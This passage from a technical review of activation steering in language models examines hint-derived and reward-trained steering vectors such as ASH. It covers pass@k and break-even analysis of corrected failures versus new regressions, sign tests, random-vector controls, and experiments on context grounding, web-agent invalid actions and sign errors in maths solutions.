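| Rotation to the question's recovering average | 80% | 82% |
| Rotation to the question's failed average | 9% | 16% |

The last two rows show that a high cosine similarity can be misleading. A question's recovering and failed averages had a mean cosine of 0.89 in Llama and 0.94 in Qwen, but one raised accuracy by 30 points or more and the other lowered it by more than 30. The two averages were mostly the same, and their opposite effects came from the small part that differed. Activations in the same layer tend to be similar anyway. Even the recovering averages of different questions from the same task had cosines of 0.83 and 0.90, so 1/√d is far too low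 a baseline for comparing averages of raw activations.

The task's average direction did not help, even on the questions used to build it. Averaging kept what the questions had in common and removed most of what set them apart, including their answers. A question's own direction may carry its answer fairly directly, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to decide which activations were recovering. On true-or-false logic questions, Llama wrote only about three tokens after the rotation, so it is hard to tell whether it solved the problem or was given the answer. On school maths problems, it wrote a short calculation of about 39 tokens, which suggests that the direction can also lead the model to do some useful work. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt.

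A useful shared direction could still exist even though the average failed. A full rotation replaces the direction that the question gave to the last activation with the task's average. Adding a smaller vector would have preserved more of the information from the question.

The difference between recovering and failed activations was partly shared across tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate the two kinds. They measured how often a probe scored a recovering activation above a failed one, which would be 50% by chance. On new questions from the same task, the probes averaged 84% for Llama and 80% for Qwen. On other tasks, the averages fell to 66% and 63%, with better transfer between tasks that needed similar reasoning. Activations early in a response were more likely to be recovering, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position.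 However, control probes that could use only position scored 52% and 51% on other tasks, so position explains little of the transfer.

A probe's weights may not be a good steering direction, because a classifier can use some activation values only to cancel noise in others. In these experiments, the weights pointed well away from the difference in means. The two directions can be much closer. For honesty, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94 between them in a Llama model, compared with 0.80 in a Qwen model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tests the two separately, along with a vector trained directly to steer.

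A property that a probe can detect may still not respond to steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a classifier detected with 71.6% accuracy when a model was prone to reason its way to a wrong answer on medical questions it could often get right. The researchers tried 29 fixed-vector steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and the results hardly changed.

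## Training one vector to replace a hint

Besides averaging activations, one can get a vector from hints by training it until the steered model tends to write what the hinted model would have written. Le and colleagues did this with Activation Steering for Hinting (ASH). The model receives half-solutions as hints during training and the vector instead at test time.

### What a model loses without its hints

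ASH builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for maths. The model writes several responses to a question, and each one earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. QUESTA, an existing method, avoids this by attaching the first half of the reference solution to the question, so that some responses succeed.

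To see what happens when the hint is gone, Le and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right. If a model writes n responses to a question and c of them are right,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two right answers out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@4 is 0.79 and pass@8 is 1. The final score is the average over all questions.

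Without hints, the pass@8 of a QUESTA-trained Qwen3-1.7B on its training questions dropped by 27.34%, and that of Qwen3-4B dropped by 10.83%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the gains in the paper are differences between scores. For example, its "1.97%" is 39.50 minus 37.53.

Le and colleagues conclude that the models had come to depend on the hint, but any model should do better when given half the solution. In a *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) experiment that involved no training with hints, removing the hints from 40 puzzles lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5.

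A fairer test compares QUESTA with ordinary GRPO when neither model gets a hint. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, QUESTA scored 0.82 and 0.65 points lower than GRPO with the two Qwen models, but 1.26 and 0.44 points higher with two Llama models. So training with hints did little harm here, but most of the benefit from the hints disappeared when they were removed.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) provides clearer evidence of dependence on hints. On one maths benchmark, a model trained with full hints scored 33.6 without them, while a model that had received hints only after failing scored 38.4. When the researchers shuffled the steps of the hints, the first model's score fell to 20.4, apparently because it still relied on them.

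*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) disputes that reinforcement learning makes models more dependent on hints. In its experiments, misleading hints lowered scores by at most 3.9 points, which supports its position. It also cites an average score of 62.6 when hints were gradually withdrawn during training, compared with 60.8 when they stayed. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a model that had grown dependent on permanent hints would also score lower.

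The content of the hint probably matters too. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that gives the factors of x² − 5x + 6. A model could have produced the first hint itself, so a solution that uses it may still help train the model to answer the question without a hint. The second hint supplies the critical step. Half of a worked solution contains many such steps, and no single vector could supply them for every new question.

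### How ASH trains the vector

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Make a hinted copy of a question by attaching the first half of its reference solution.
2. Let the model write four responses to the hinted copy and four to the plain question, without steering.
3. Update the vector so that it favours the hinted responses over the plain ones.
4. Update the model's weights with GRPO on both groups of responses, computing the advantages separately for each group.

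Le and colleagues train the vector before updating the weights because the responses came from the model as it was at the start of the round. In the final round, they skip the weight update, so the vector still fits the finished model. At test time, they add the vector at every token in the model's middle layer. This is persistent steering, and the vector's length already sets its strength.

The loss in the third step is adapted from direct preference optimisation, a method for training a model to prefer one response to another. For each pair of responses, it is

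loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of hinted response − gain of plain response))

gain of a response o = ln π_v(o | q) − ln π(o | q)

π(o | q) is the probability that the model gives response o to the plain question q, and π_v is the same probability with the vector added. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1.

Suppose the vector raises the log-probability of the hinted response by 6 and lowers that of the plain response by 4. The difference in gains is 10, which is multiplied by 0.1 to give a loss of −ln σ(1), or 0.31. Without the vector, the loss would be 0.69.

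Both probabilities are computed for the question without the hint, so the vector has to make up for the missing hint. The loss doesn't depend on whether either response is correct, so it will reward any feature that separates the two groups, including useless ones, such as starting midway through a solution because the hint had covered the beginning.

### Why the common part of the hint survives

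ASH fits one vector to 15,000 questions. While the vector is still small, each pair of responses moves it in the direction g⁺ − g, where g⁺ is the direction that raises the log-probability of the hinted response fastest and g is the corresponding direction for the plain response.

One training question is about numbers that divide powers of ten, and its hint lists the divisors of 10, 100 and 1,000. Training on this question will push the vector partly towards those divisors, while a geometry question would push it towards something else. Over many questions, the pushes specific to each one mostly cancel and the common push remains, as when averaging directions.

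However, DeepSeek-R1, another language model, wrote all the reference solutions, so the common part is not necessarily better reasoning. The vector may partly reflect how DeepSeek-R1 writes.

### What the theorem guarantees

Le and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the steered model's success rate on a question can be from the hinted model's:

|success rate with hint − success rate with vector| ≤ √(2 × KL)

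The KL divergence here compares the two models' probabilities for whole responses. The proof assumes only that the reward lies between 0 and 1. It bounds the gap by the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound that difference in terms of the KL divergence. The same bound holds for any two ways of producing responses, so it gives no particular reason to expect a vector to work.

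The limit is also loose for long answers, because the divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. If the divergence between the two models averaged 0.001 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a divergence of 1. The theorem's limit on the gap in success rates would then be 1.41, but the gap can never exceed 1 anyway. A tighter proof would halve the limit to 0.71, which is still weak.

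Nor does the theorem show that training the vector reduces the divergence. Le and colleagues expect it to, by analogy with preference optimisation, but the loss doesn't aim exactly at the hinted model. If a vector could produce any distribution at all, the loss would be lowest when each response's probability had changed by the factor

(probability with hint / probability without hint)^(1/β)

before rescaling. With β = 1 this would reproduce the hinted model. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response that the hint made twice as likely would become 1,024 times as likely. A single vector can't get anywhere near this optimum, so training may still bring the two models closer. Whether it does is an empirical matter.

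### What the vector adds

Removing the hint lowered ASH-trained models' pass@8 on the training questions by 21.33 and 8.13 points. The vector restored 11.11 and 4.51 points, about half of each loss.

The next table gives the average pass@8 without hints on four sets of competition problems. HILL, the method from *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, was the strongest of the earlier methods.

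| Model | GRPO | QUESTA | HILL | ASH, vector off | ASH, vector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.66 | 34.84 | 37.53 | 35.72 | 39.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.54 | 49.89 | 53.58 | 51.28 | 55.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.97 | 18.23 | 20.77 | 18.93 | 22.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.29 | 29.73 | 33.04 | 30.53 | 35.19 |

The last two columns separate the effect of the vector from that of the weight training. With the vector off, the smaller Qwen model is no better than one trained with GRPO, so nearly all of its gain comes from the vector. In the smaller Llama model, about two thirds of the gain comes from the vector.

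The vector added an average of 1.72 to 3.13 points on two other benchmarks, Minerva and GPQA-Diamond. It also raised scores outside mathematics without more training, by 3.74 to 9.12 points on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, and by 1.54 to 3.00 points on a coding benchmark.

Some of these gains amount to very few questions. Each of the two AIME competitions in the average has only 30 problems, so the vector's gain of 4.51 points for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 is little more than one problem. Le and colleagues give no error bars. They say they sampled eight responses per question, but the scores must average over more than that, because with only eight, every pass@8 score on AIME would be a multiple of 3.33, and the reported 23.79 isn't. Still, the vector raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main experiment, which would be unlikely if it did nothing.

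They did not try a random vector of the same length. They also did not add the trained vector to a model that had never been trained on hinted questions, so the vector may work only in a model that has learned to use hints.

Whether to keep the vector at test time seems to depend on how it was used in training. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added vectors to a model's activations while training its weights on reference answers. For a small Qwen model on school maths problems, this raised accuracy from 59.14% to as much as 64.14% with no vector at test time, while training with random vectors lowered it to 54.82%. Adding the vector again at test time removed the gain. In ASH, the weights never train with the vector added, so they cannot absorb its effect.

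### What pass@8 can hide

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all eight responses and another in none. After steering, it answers each question correctly in one of eight responses. Its pass@8 has risen from 50% to 100%, but its pass@1 has fallen from 50% to 12.5%, so a user who asks only once is much less likely to get a correct answer.

A vector could raise pass@8 just by making the answers more varied, especially on multiple-choice tests. On questions with four options, like those in GPQA-Diamond and LogiQA, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Le and colleagues report the same pattern for pass@1, which makes varied answers less likely to be the whole explanation.

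Even pass@1 reflects only the net gain. *Puzzling-Bench* ran 215 puzzles twice with identical prompts. Accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and 9 to 13 went the other way. ASH's benchmark averages don't show how many right answers the vector made wrong, or how many would have changed without it.

Le and colleagues describe only one failure in detail, on a question that asks for the smallest base b in which 777 is a fourth power. The answer is 18, since 777 in base 18 is 2,401, or 7⁴. The steered 1.7B model looked for a square instead and answered 2, although base 2 has no digit 7. The 4B model found b = 18 but gave 2,401 as its answer.

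Le and colleagues think steering made the models drift from the question because a single vector has limited capacity, and they suggest using separate vectors for particular tasks or questions. That is plausible, since a vector trained to leave out the details of each question can't help a model keep track of them. But they don't show what the same models answered without steering, so the models may make these mistakes anyway.

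ASH also provides little evidence about whether different kinds of hints share a direction, because every hint was the first half of a solution. The vector captures something common to many examples of that one kind. A direct test would be to train the vector on partial solutions and see whether it can replace another kind of hint, such as a reminder of the method.

### A vector from proof prompts

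A vector can replace this sort of help without training. Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, studied models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They took about 7,400 pairs of prompts, where each pair covered the same proof step but only one prompt included an explanation in ordinary language. They computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token, then added this vector at two late layers while the model wrote its proofs.

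On the 244 theorems of miniF2F, the share proved rose from 26.6% to 28.1% for one model and from 28.7% to 32.4% for another. For the strongest model, InternLM2.5-StepProver, it rose from 48.2% (117 theorems) to 66.4% (162). On the harder PutnamBench, the number of problems solved rose only from 6 to 7 out of 657.

The steered models wrote comments in ordinary language between the formal steps. Some comments were wrong even though the proof was right, so the vector may have helped more by changing the form of the proof than by improving the reasoning.

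Kirtania and Iyer say that steering also produced more failures, which they attribute to biases in the data behind the vector. They don't count the theorems that the model could prove only without steering, so 45 is a net gain. The model also makes many attempts and Lean rejects the bad ones, so, as with pass@8, a wrong step does little harm if another attempt succeeds. The same vector could do more harm where nothing checks the answer.

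### What reward-trained vectors do inside a model

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) also trained vectors, but they rewarded right answers instead of using hints. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, they froze a model's weights and trained one vector at each layer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on MATH from 32.51% to 50.81%, close to the 52.39% it reached when they trained all its weights.

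Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 1.51% to 51.39%, higher than its score with full training. The very low starting score suggests that part of the gain came from formatting, since a correct answer counted only if the model put it in a box.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out how such gains arise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks before training and 43.8% after full training. With a vector at one of the best middle layers, the model averaged about 40%, and with one at the last layer, it averaged 29.4%.

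After the last layer, the model only converts its activations to token probabilities, so a vector added there can only make certain tokens more or less likely. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a vector added at every token can get most of its benefit from its effect on the first token, and may even do harm at later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opening word equivalent to the vector was "Step". When the model always chose its most likely token, the word on its own did better than the vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbed later tokens because it always stayed on.

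One layer earlier, the Qwen vector worked differently, leaving the attention patterns unchanged and acting mainly through the last layer's MLP. It made the model more likely to write "To" and words about the process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too soon.

A vector that improves answers may not be the only one that can. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. One fixed vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. They then trained more sets of vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On science questions, a small model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth.

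The result may depend on steering several layers together. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, orthogonal vectors trained at a single layer (14 or 15) did not match the original. But if several unrelated vectors can produce the same improvement, a low cosine between vectors trained for different hints would not prove that the hints work differently.

Similar vectors may be more informative. Cai and colleagues found that different training setups for the same task produced broadly similar vectors. They also trained models on different science subjects. The more similar two subjects' vectors were, the more training on one subject improved answers in the other. The fit was close (R² = 0.91), but it is based on only six pairs of subjects.

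## Counting corrected failures and new regressions

To count corrected failures and new regressions, a researcher has the model answer each question once with steering and once without, then sorts the questions into four groups:

| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without steering** | Still right | New regression |
| **Wrong without steering** | Corrected failure | Still wrong |

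### Net gain and the break-even point

Let a be the model's accuracy without steering, f the share of wrong answers that steering corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. A share 1 − a of the questions starts out wrong and a share a starts out right, so

net gain per question = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a vector corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils only 4% of right ones. On 1,000 questions, the result depends on how good the model already was:

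| Accuracy without steering | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 of 500 | 20 of 500 | +130 |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 36 of 900 | −6 |

The more accurate model loses because it has nine right answers for every wrong one, so even a small b outweighs a large f. Setting the net gain to zero gives the break-even value:

b = f(1 − a) / a

With f at 30%, the vector breaks even if it spoils 30% of right answers at 50% baseline accuracy, but only 3.3% at 90% and 0.3% at 99%. The break-even accuracy is a = f / (f + b), or about 88% for this vector, and above that it spoils more answers than it fixes.

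f and b also vary between models. Hou and colleagues wrote text hints for image questions. The hints corrected about 50% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's errors and made 6% of its right answers wrong, compared with 38% and 3% for the more accurate Claude 4.5 Opus. The break-even value of b for Opus was just under 4%, so its net gain was close to zero.

Similar numbers of changed answers can also produce very different net gains. *VideoACE* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, compares models' answers after one pass with their answers after inspecting the video further. The extra inspection corrected 217 of Qwen3.8-Flash's answers and made 90 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 127. For Qwen3.7-Flash, it corrected 146 and made 116 wrong, a net gain of 30.

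### The sign test

If steering were as likely to help as to harm, each changed answer would be like a coin toss. The exact sign test calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It ignores questions that stayed right or stayed wrong, because they don't favour either side. If n answers changed and the larger of the two groups has c of them, then

p = 2 × probability of at least c heads in n tosses

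The factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. When answers are scored as right or wrong, this is the exact form of McNemar's test, which is what most papers call it.

If a vector corrects six answers and spoils none, p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. If it corrects 36 and spoils 30, the net gain is still six, but p is about 0.54. The table above has the reverse counts, 30 corrected and 36 spoiled, and so the same p-value. A real experiment with those counts would not show that the vector does harm on balance, but the vector would still have changed 66 answers, including 36 correct ones that a user may have relied on.

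Comparing answers question by question also makes small effects easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, for models that solve about half of them. A researcher who treats the two sets of results as unrelated would need a difference of 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

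### Answers that change without steering

Averaging helps because models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a second run gives some different answers even if nothing has changed. If a model gets a question right with probability p, its answer changes from right to wrong between two runs with probability p(1 − p), and from wrong to right with the same probability. On 200 questions, each of which the model gets right half the time, a rerun would change about 50 answers from wrong to right and about 50 from right to wrong.

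These changes cancel on average, so they don't bias the net gain, but they make both f and b look larger than they are. They are also easy to miss if you look only at accuracy, as in the repeated *Puzzling-Bench* runs. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) notes that the variation in an agent's score understates how many cases change outcome.

Rerunning the model without steering measures this noise. The researcher sorts the questions into the same four groups using two unsteered runs, then compares the counts with those from the steered run. A better method is to sample several answers to each question under both conditions and compare the success rates. Wang found that variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so repeated answers can help more than one might expect.

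A rerun matters most when a researcher tests a vector only on questions the model has already got wrong. Of the 200 uncertain questions above, the model would get about 100 wrong on its first try. A second try without steering would "correct" 50 of them, which gives an f of 50%.

Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness of sampling, but some noise remains. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round their sums, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. That order can depend on how many requests the computer processes together, and a tiny difference can swap two nearly tied tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical effects hardly matter for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but are significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore includes a run with the steering strength set to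 zero, which shows how much the answers change between software setups.

### Random vectors change answers too

The random-direction control shows what happens when a researcher adds an irrelevant vector, which a rerun doesn't show. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 20 random vectors with vectors chosen for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Several of the chosen vectors changed the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, no more than the random ones did. Without the control, these changes would have looked like better diagnosis.

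One random vector isn't enough as a control, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the measured behaviour by 6.58 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.92 to 11.16. The direction built for the task had much larger effects, but a weaker effect could easily have been confused with noise.

*SteerCheck* (2026) uses stricter comparisons than a fully random vector. It draws some vectors from the eight directions along which the activations vary most. It makes others from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but reverses the subtraction for a random selection of pairs before averaging. This aims to remove only what the pairs have in common, although the result can still point partly along the original vector.

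Real directions can pass tests of this kind. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), contrastive activation addition shifted behaviour as intended by 0.124 on average. The shift was close to zero for random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did.

### A vector that helped 14 items and hurt none

Most early steering research reported averages, which hid the variation between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* as the first work to report this variation. They steered two models on 40 datasets at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how quickly the intended answer's score rose with strength for each question. In several datasets, the score fell as strength increased for almost half the questions. Part of the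 variation between questions depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though the training examples had both labels equally often.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) applies the idea to answers as well as their scores. Gupta and Gupta studied context grounding, which means following a passage in the prompt even when it contradicts what the model has memorised. They kept the 137 of 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer correctly without a passage. They then added a passage with an altered fact and counted a success if the model gave the passage's answer instead of the memorised one.

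Their direction was the average activation on items where the model followed the passage minus the average where it followed its memory. Every prompt contained a passage, so this is not a hint direction. They added it at the last token position in layer 21 during generation. The table lists the results as item counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Condition | Followed the passage | Helped | Hurt |
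|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64 (46.7%) | | |
| Strength 20 | 78 (56.9%) | 14 (10.2%) | 0 |
| Strength 25 | 78 (56.9%) | 16 (11.7%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Random vector, strength 25 | 62 (45.3%) | 2 (1.5%) | 4 (2.9%) |
| Strength 30 | 80 (58.4%) | | |
| Preference training | 104 (75.9%) | | |

The percentages for items helped and hurt are shares of all 137 items, whereas f is a share of the 73 original failures and b is a share of the 64 items that were originally correct. At strength 20, steering corrected 14 failures, so f is 19%, and it caused no new ones, so b is 0. The sign test gives p = 0.0001 for 14 against 0. But with only 64 originally correct items, this result is still compatible with a true b of up to about 4.6%.

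Raising the steering strength from 20 to 25 corrected two more items but broke two others, so accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy alone would not show this change.

Training the model with direct preference optimisation produced a net gain of 40 items, far more than steering. Steering at strength 20 produced a net gain of 14, or 35% of that. Gupta and Gupta also report a recovery of 40%, but this was at strength 30, with a net gain of 16. At that strength, the KL divergence from the unsteered model was 0.170, above their limit of 0.1 for side effects.

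At strength 20, the model followed the passage on 78 items with the real vector and 63 with a random one. The paper reports p = 0.00027, which matches a sign test if 16 items succeeded only with the real vector and one succeeded only with the random vector. The vector's direction therefore clearly affected the result, not just its size.

Rewording the prompt worked about as well, though. When the prompt attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the model followed the passage on 76 items. Adding the vector to that prompt raised the number to 83, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.118).

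The same paper shows that a score can mislead if steering changes which answers it counts. If success is the share of answers that follow the passage among those that follow either the passage or memory, the score leaves out answers that follow neither, and steering can increase their number. In one experiment on removing the direction, Gupta and Gupta first measured an effect of −4.0 percentage points, then −16.2 after correcting for this. They recommend choosing the items before any steering and keeping the same set throughout, which is also the only way to fill in the two-by-two table properly.

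The scoring is less certain. It checks whether each answer's words appear in the model's response, so a response can count even if it mentions an answer without choosing it. One of the researchers labelled 20 responses from steering experiments without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with them on 75% of the responses. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower, but a few errors would matter when only 14 items changed.

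Subtracting activations without a passage from activations with one gave a vector whose cosine similarity to the direction for following the passage was only 0.146. The presence of a text and the model's reliance on it may therefore correspond to largely different directions, which is relevant to directions built from hints.

### A web agent that chooses missing buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a messier task in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, used live websites and had to choose each action from a list of what the page allowed. It invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. When looking for a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type in a search box that was not on the list.

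The researchers trained a linear probe to tell valid actions from invented ones and used its weights as the steering direction. This direction also came from outcomes, not hints. They took it from layer 17 at the point where the agent starts to name a page element. The fix rate below is the share of invented actions that became valid, and the break rate is the share of valid actions that became invented. The last column combines these two rates using the agent's overall rate of invented actions.

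| Strength | Fix rate | Break rate | Net gain per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | +143 |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | +226 |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | +231 |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | −44 |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | −653 |

At strength 40, steering would fix 278 invented actions per 1,000 and break 47 valid ones. About 95 invented actions would remain, half of them new. Raising the strength from 20 to 40 adds 32 fixes but 26 new errors, so the weaker setting may be better if new errors do more harm than old ones.

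Subtracting the break rate from the fix rate would give a misleading 78.4 points instead of 23.1. Aghzal and colleagues use this subtraction to rank a different kind of intervention, scaling the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. One setting fixed 8.33% of invented actions and broke 7.11% of valid ones, so they rank it with a net gain of 1.23 points. But valid actions were twice as common as invented ones, so on 1,000 typical actions this setting would fix 27 and break 48.

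The vector's 85.4% fix rate is probably somewhat optimistic. It tied for the highest among 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 41 invented actions and 129 valid ones. The experiment also had no random-direction control, although a random push seems unlikely to turn so many invented elements into ones that are on the page. The fix rate doesn't show how many more tasks the agent would complete, because a valid action may not be useful.

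The researchers then changed the prompt's list of actions from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list. With the same vector at strength 40, the fix rate fell to 58.1% while the break rate stayed at 7.0%. If the agent invented actions equally often under both formats, the net gain would fall from 231 to 142 per 1,000. The vector still helped, but part of what the probe had learned was evidently specific to the original format.

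Small changes of format can matter even more. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compared steering vectors with random ones under several ways of labelling the answers. The steering vectors beat the random ones by an average of 4.94 standardised units with the original labels, but by about zero with the labels reversed. A vector tested in one format may therefore encode a preference for a label, which would correct or spoil answers depending on which label the right option has.

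### Why some vectors spoil few right answers

In both the grounding and web-agent experiments, the desired change was the same for every item. When the model already follows the passage on an item, steering towards the passage pushes it further in the right direction, so steering should cause a regression only by disturbing something else.

Let the margin m be the score of the right answer minus the score of its strongest rival, and let s be the amount that steering adds to m. Steering corrects a failure if m is negative and m + s is positive, and it causes a regression if m is positive and m + s is negative. If s is positive for every question, steering causes no regressions, whatever the baseline accuracy. If s is positive for half the questions and negative for the other half, steering will correct some answers that were narrowly wrong and break some that were narrowly right. This second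 case is close to the datasets in which Tan and colleagues found that almost half the inputs moved the wrong way.

Whether s is positive also depends on which answers count as correct. The model knew the true answer to each of the 137 grounding questions, and the passages contradicted it. If the answers had been scored against the facts, the same vector at strength 20 would have corrected none of them and made up to 14 correct answers wrong.

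Both models also had many failures to correct, since they started at 47% and 67%. At the fix and break rates for strength 40, the web agent's vector would produce no net gain once 92% of the agent's actions were valid without steering.

Errors are harder to correct with a fixed vector when the right answer differs between questions. A vector that turns wrong minus signs into plus signs can't be expected to help where the model wrongly wrote a plus, and *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports this pattern for two of its models. A general correctness direction would avoid this problem if it raised the margin of whichever answer was right. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* looked for such a direction and tested it on 512 arithmetic problems, with little success. Steering at more points in the solution changed more outcomes, but most of the additional changes were for the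 worse.

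## Directions that move right and wrong answers together

A fixed vector is most likely to cause regressions when it represents a tendency that is right on some questions and wrong on others, such as writing a minus sign or sticking to an answer that a user has questioned. A vector that favours the minus sign everywhere can correct a wrong plus sign, but it also pushes every correct plus sign towards a minus.

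The directions in this section are relevant to hints, although none came from comparing questions with and without a hint. A hint may also change a general tendency, such as how readily the model settles on an answer, and a difference in mean activations would include that change along with anything more useful.

### Minus signs, right and wrong

In an example from *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Qwen 2.5 72B gets every product and sum in a determinant right but writes a minus where the method requires a plus, so it answers 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected sign errors like this from five models on two tasks, 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts, along with correct solutions in which the model had written the same kind of sign.

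The researchers built the direction from the model's weights rather than its activations. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for that token. They took the vector for "−", subtracted the vector for "+", rescaled the result to match the activations and set its length to 1. Moving an activation along this direction raises the score of "−" relative to "+".

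They then removed the direction from the output of two late layers, at the one token where the model chooses the sign:

new output = old output − strength × (old output · direction) × direction

The term in brackets measures how far the layer's output points towards minus. If it is 4, a strength of 1 reduces it to 0, a strength of 2 to −4 and a strength of 3 to −8. A strength above 1 therefore turns a push towards minus into a push towards plus.

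The researchers scored fixed text rather than free generation. They fed each solution back to the model up to the sign and checked whether the removal step gave the other sign the higher score. The number of flips rose with strength in four of the five models. The table gives the results at a strength of 3.

| Model | Task | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs broken in correct solutions | Plus signs broken in correct solutions |
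|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Determinants | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| | Integration | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 | 79 of 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Determinants | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| | Integration | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Determinants | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| | Integration | 33 of 61 | 64 of 175 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Determinants | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
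| | Integration | 13 of 35 | 0 of 50 | No cases |
| Phi-4 14B | Determinants | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |
| | Integration | 4 of 108 | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |

A random vector of the same size flipped only one of the 923 signs in the first column of results and broke no correct signs, so the choice of direction clearly matters. The direction represents minus signs in general, not just wrong ones. The clearest evidence comes from Llama on determinants, where the removal step flipped 35% of the minus signs in wrong solutions and 95% of those in correct solutions, while all 72 correct plus signs stayed the same.

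A wrong solution can contain a correct minus sign, and 10 of Mistral's 62 flips on determinants and 2 of its 69 on integration reversed a sign that was already right. On determinants, the step therefore corrected 28% of the wrong cases and broke 63% of the correct minus signs. By the break-even rule, using it on every minus sign would fix more signs than it broke only if fewer than about 31% of them were already right. For Gemma the threshold is 40%, but it took 4,050 determinant problems to find 218 sign errors in that model, so its minus signs must be right far more often than that.

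A second experiment also suggests that these layers contain no separate error signal. The researchers replaced one layer's output at the sign with its average output from correct solutions, which repaired almost no errors. Using the average from wrong solutions instead broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral but none of 130 in Llama.

### Why the same push has different effects

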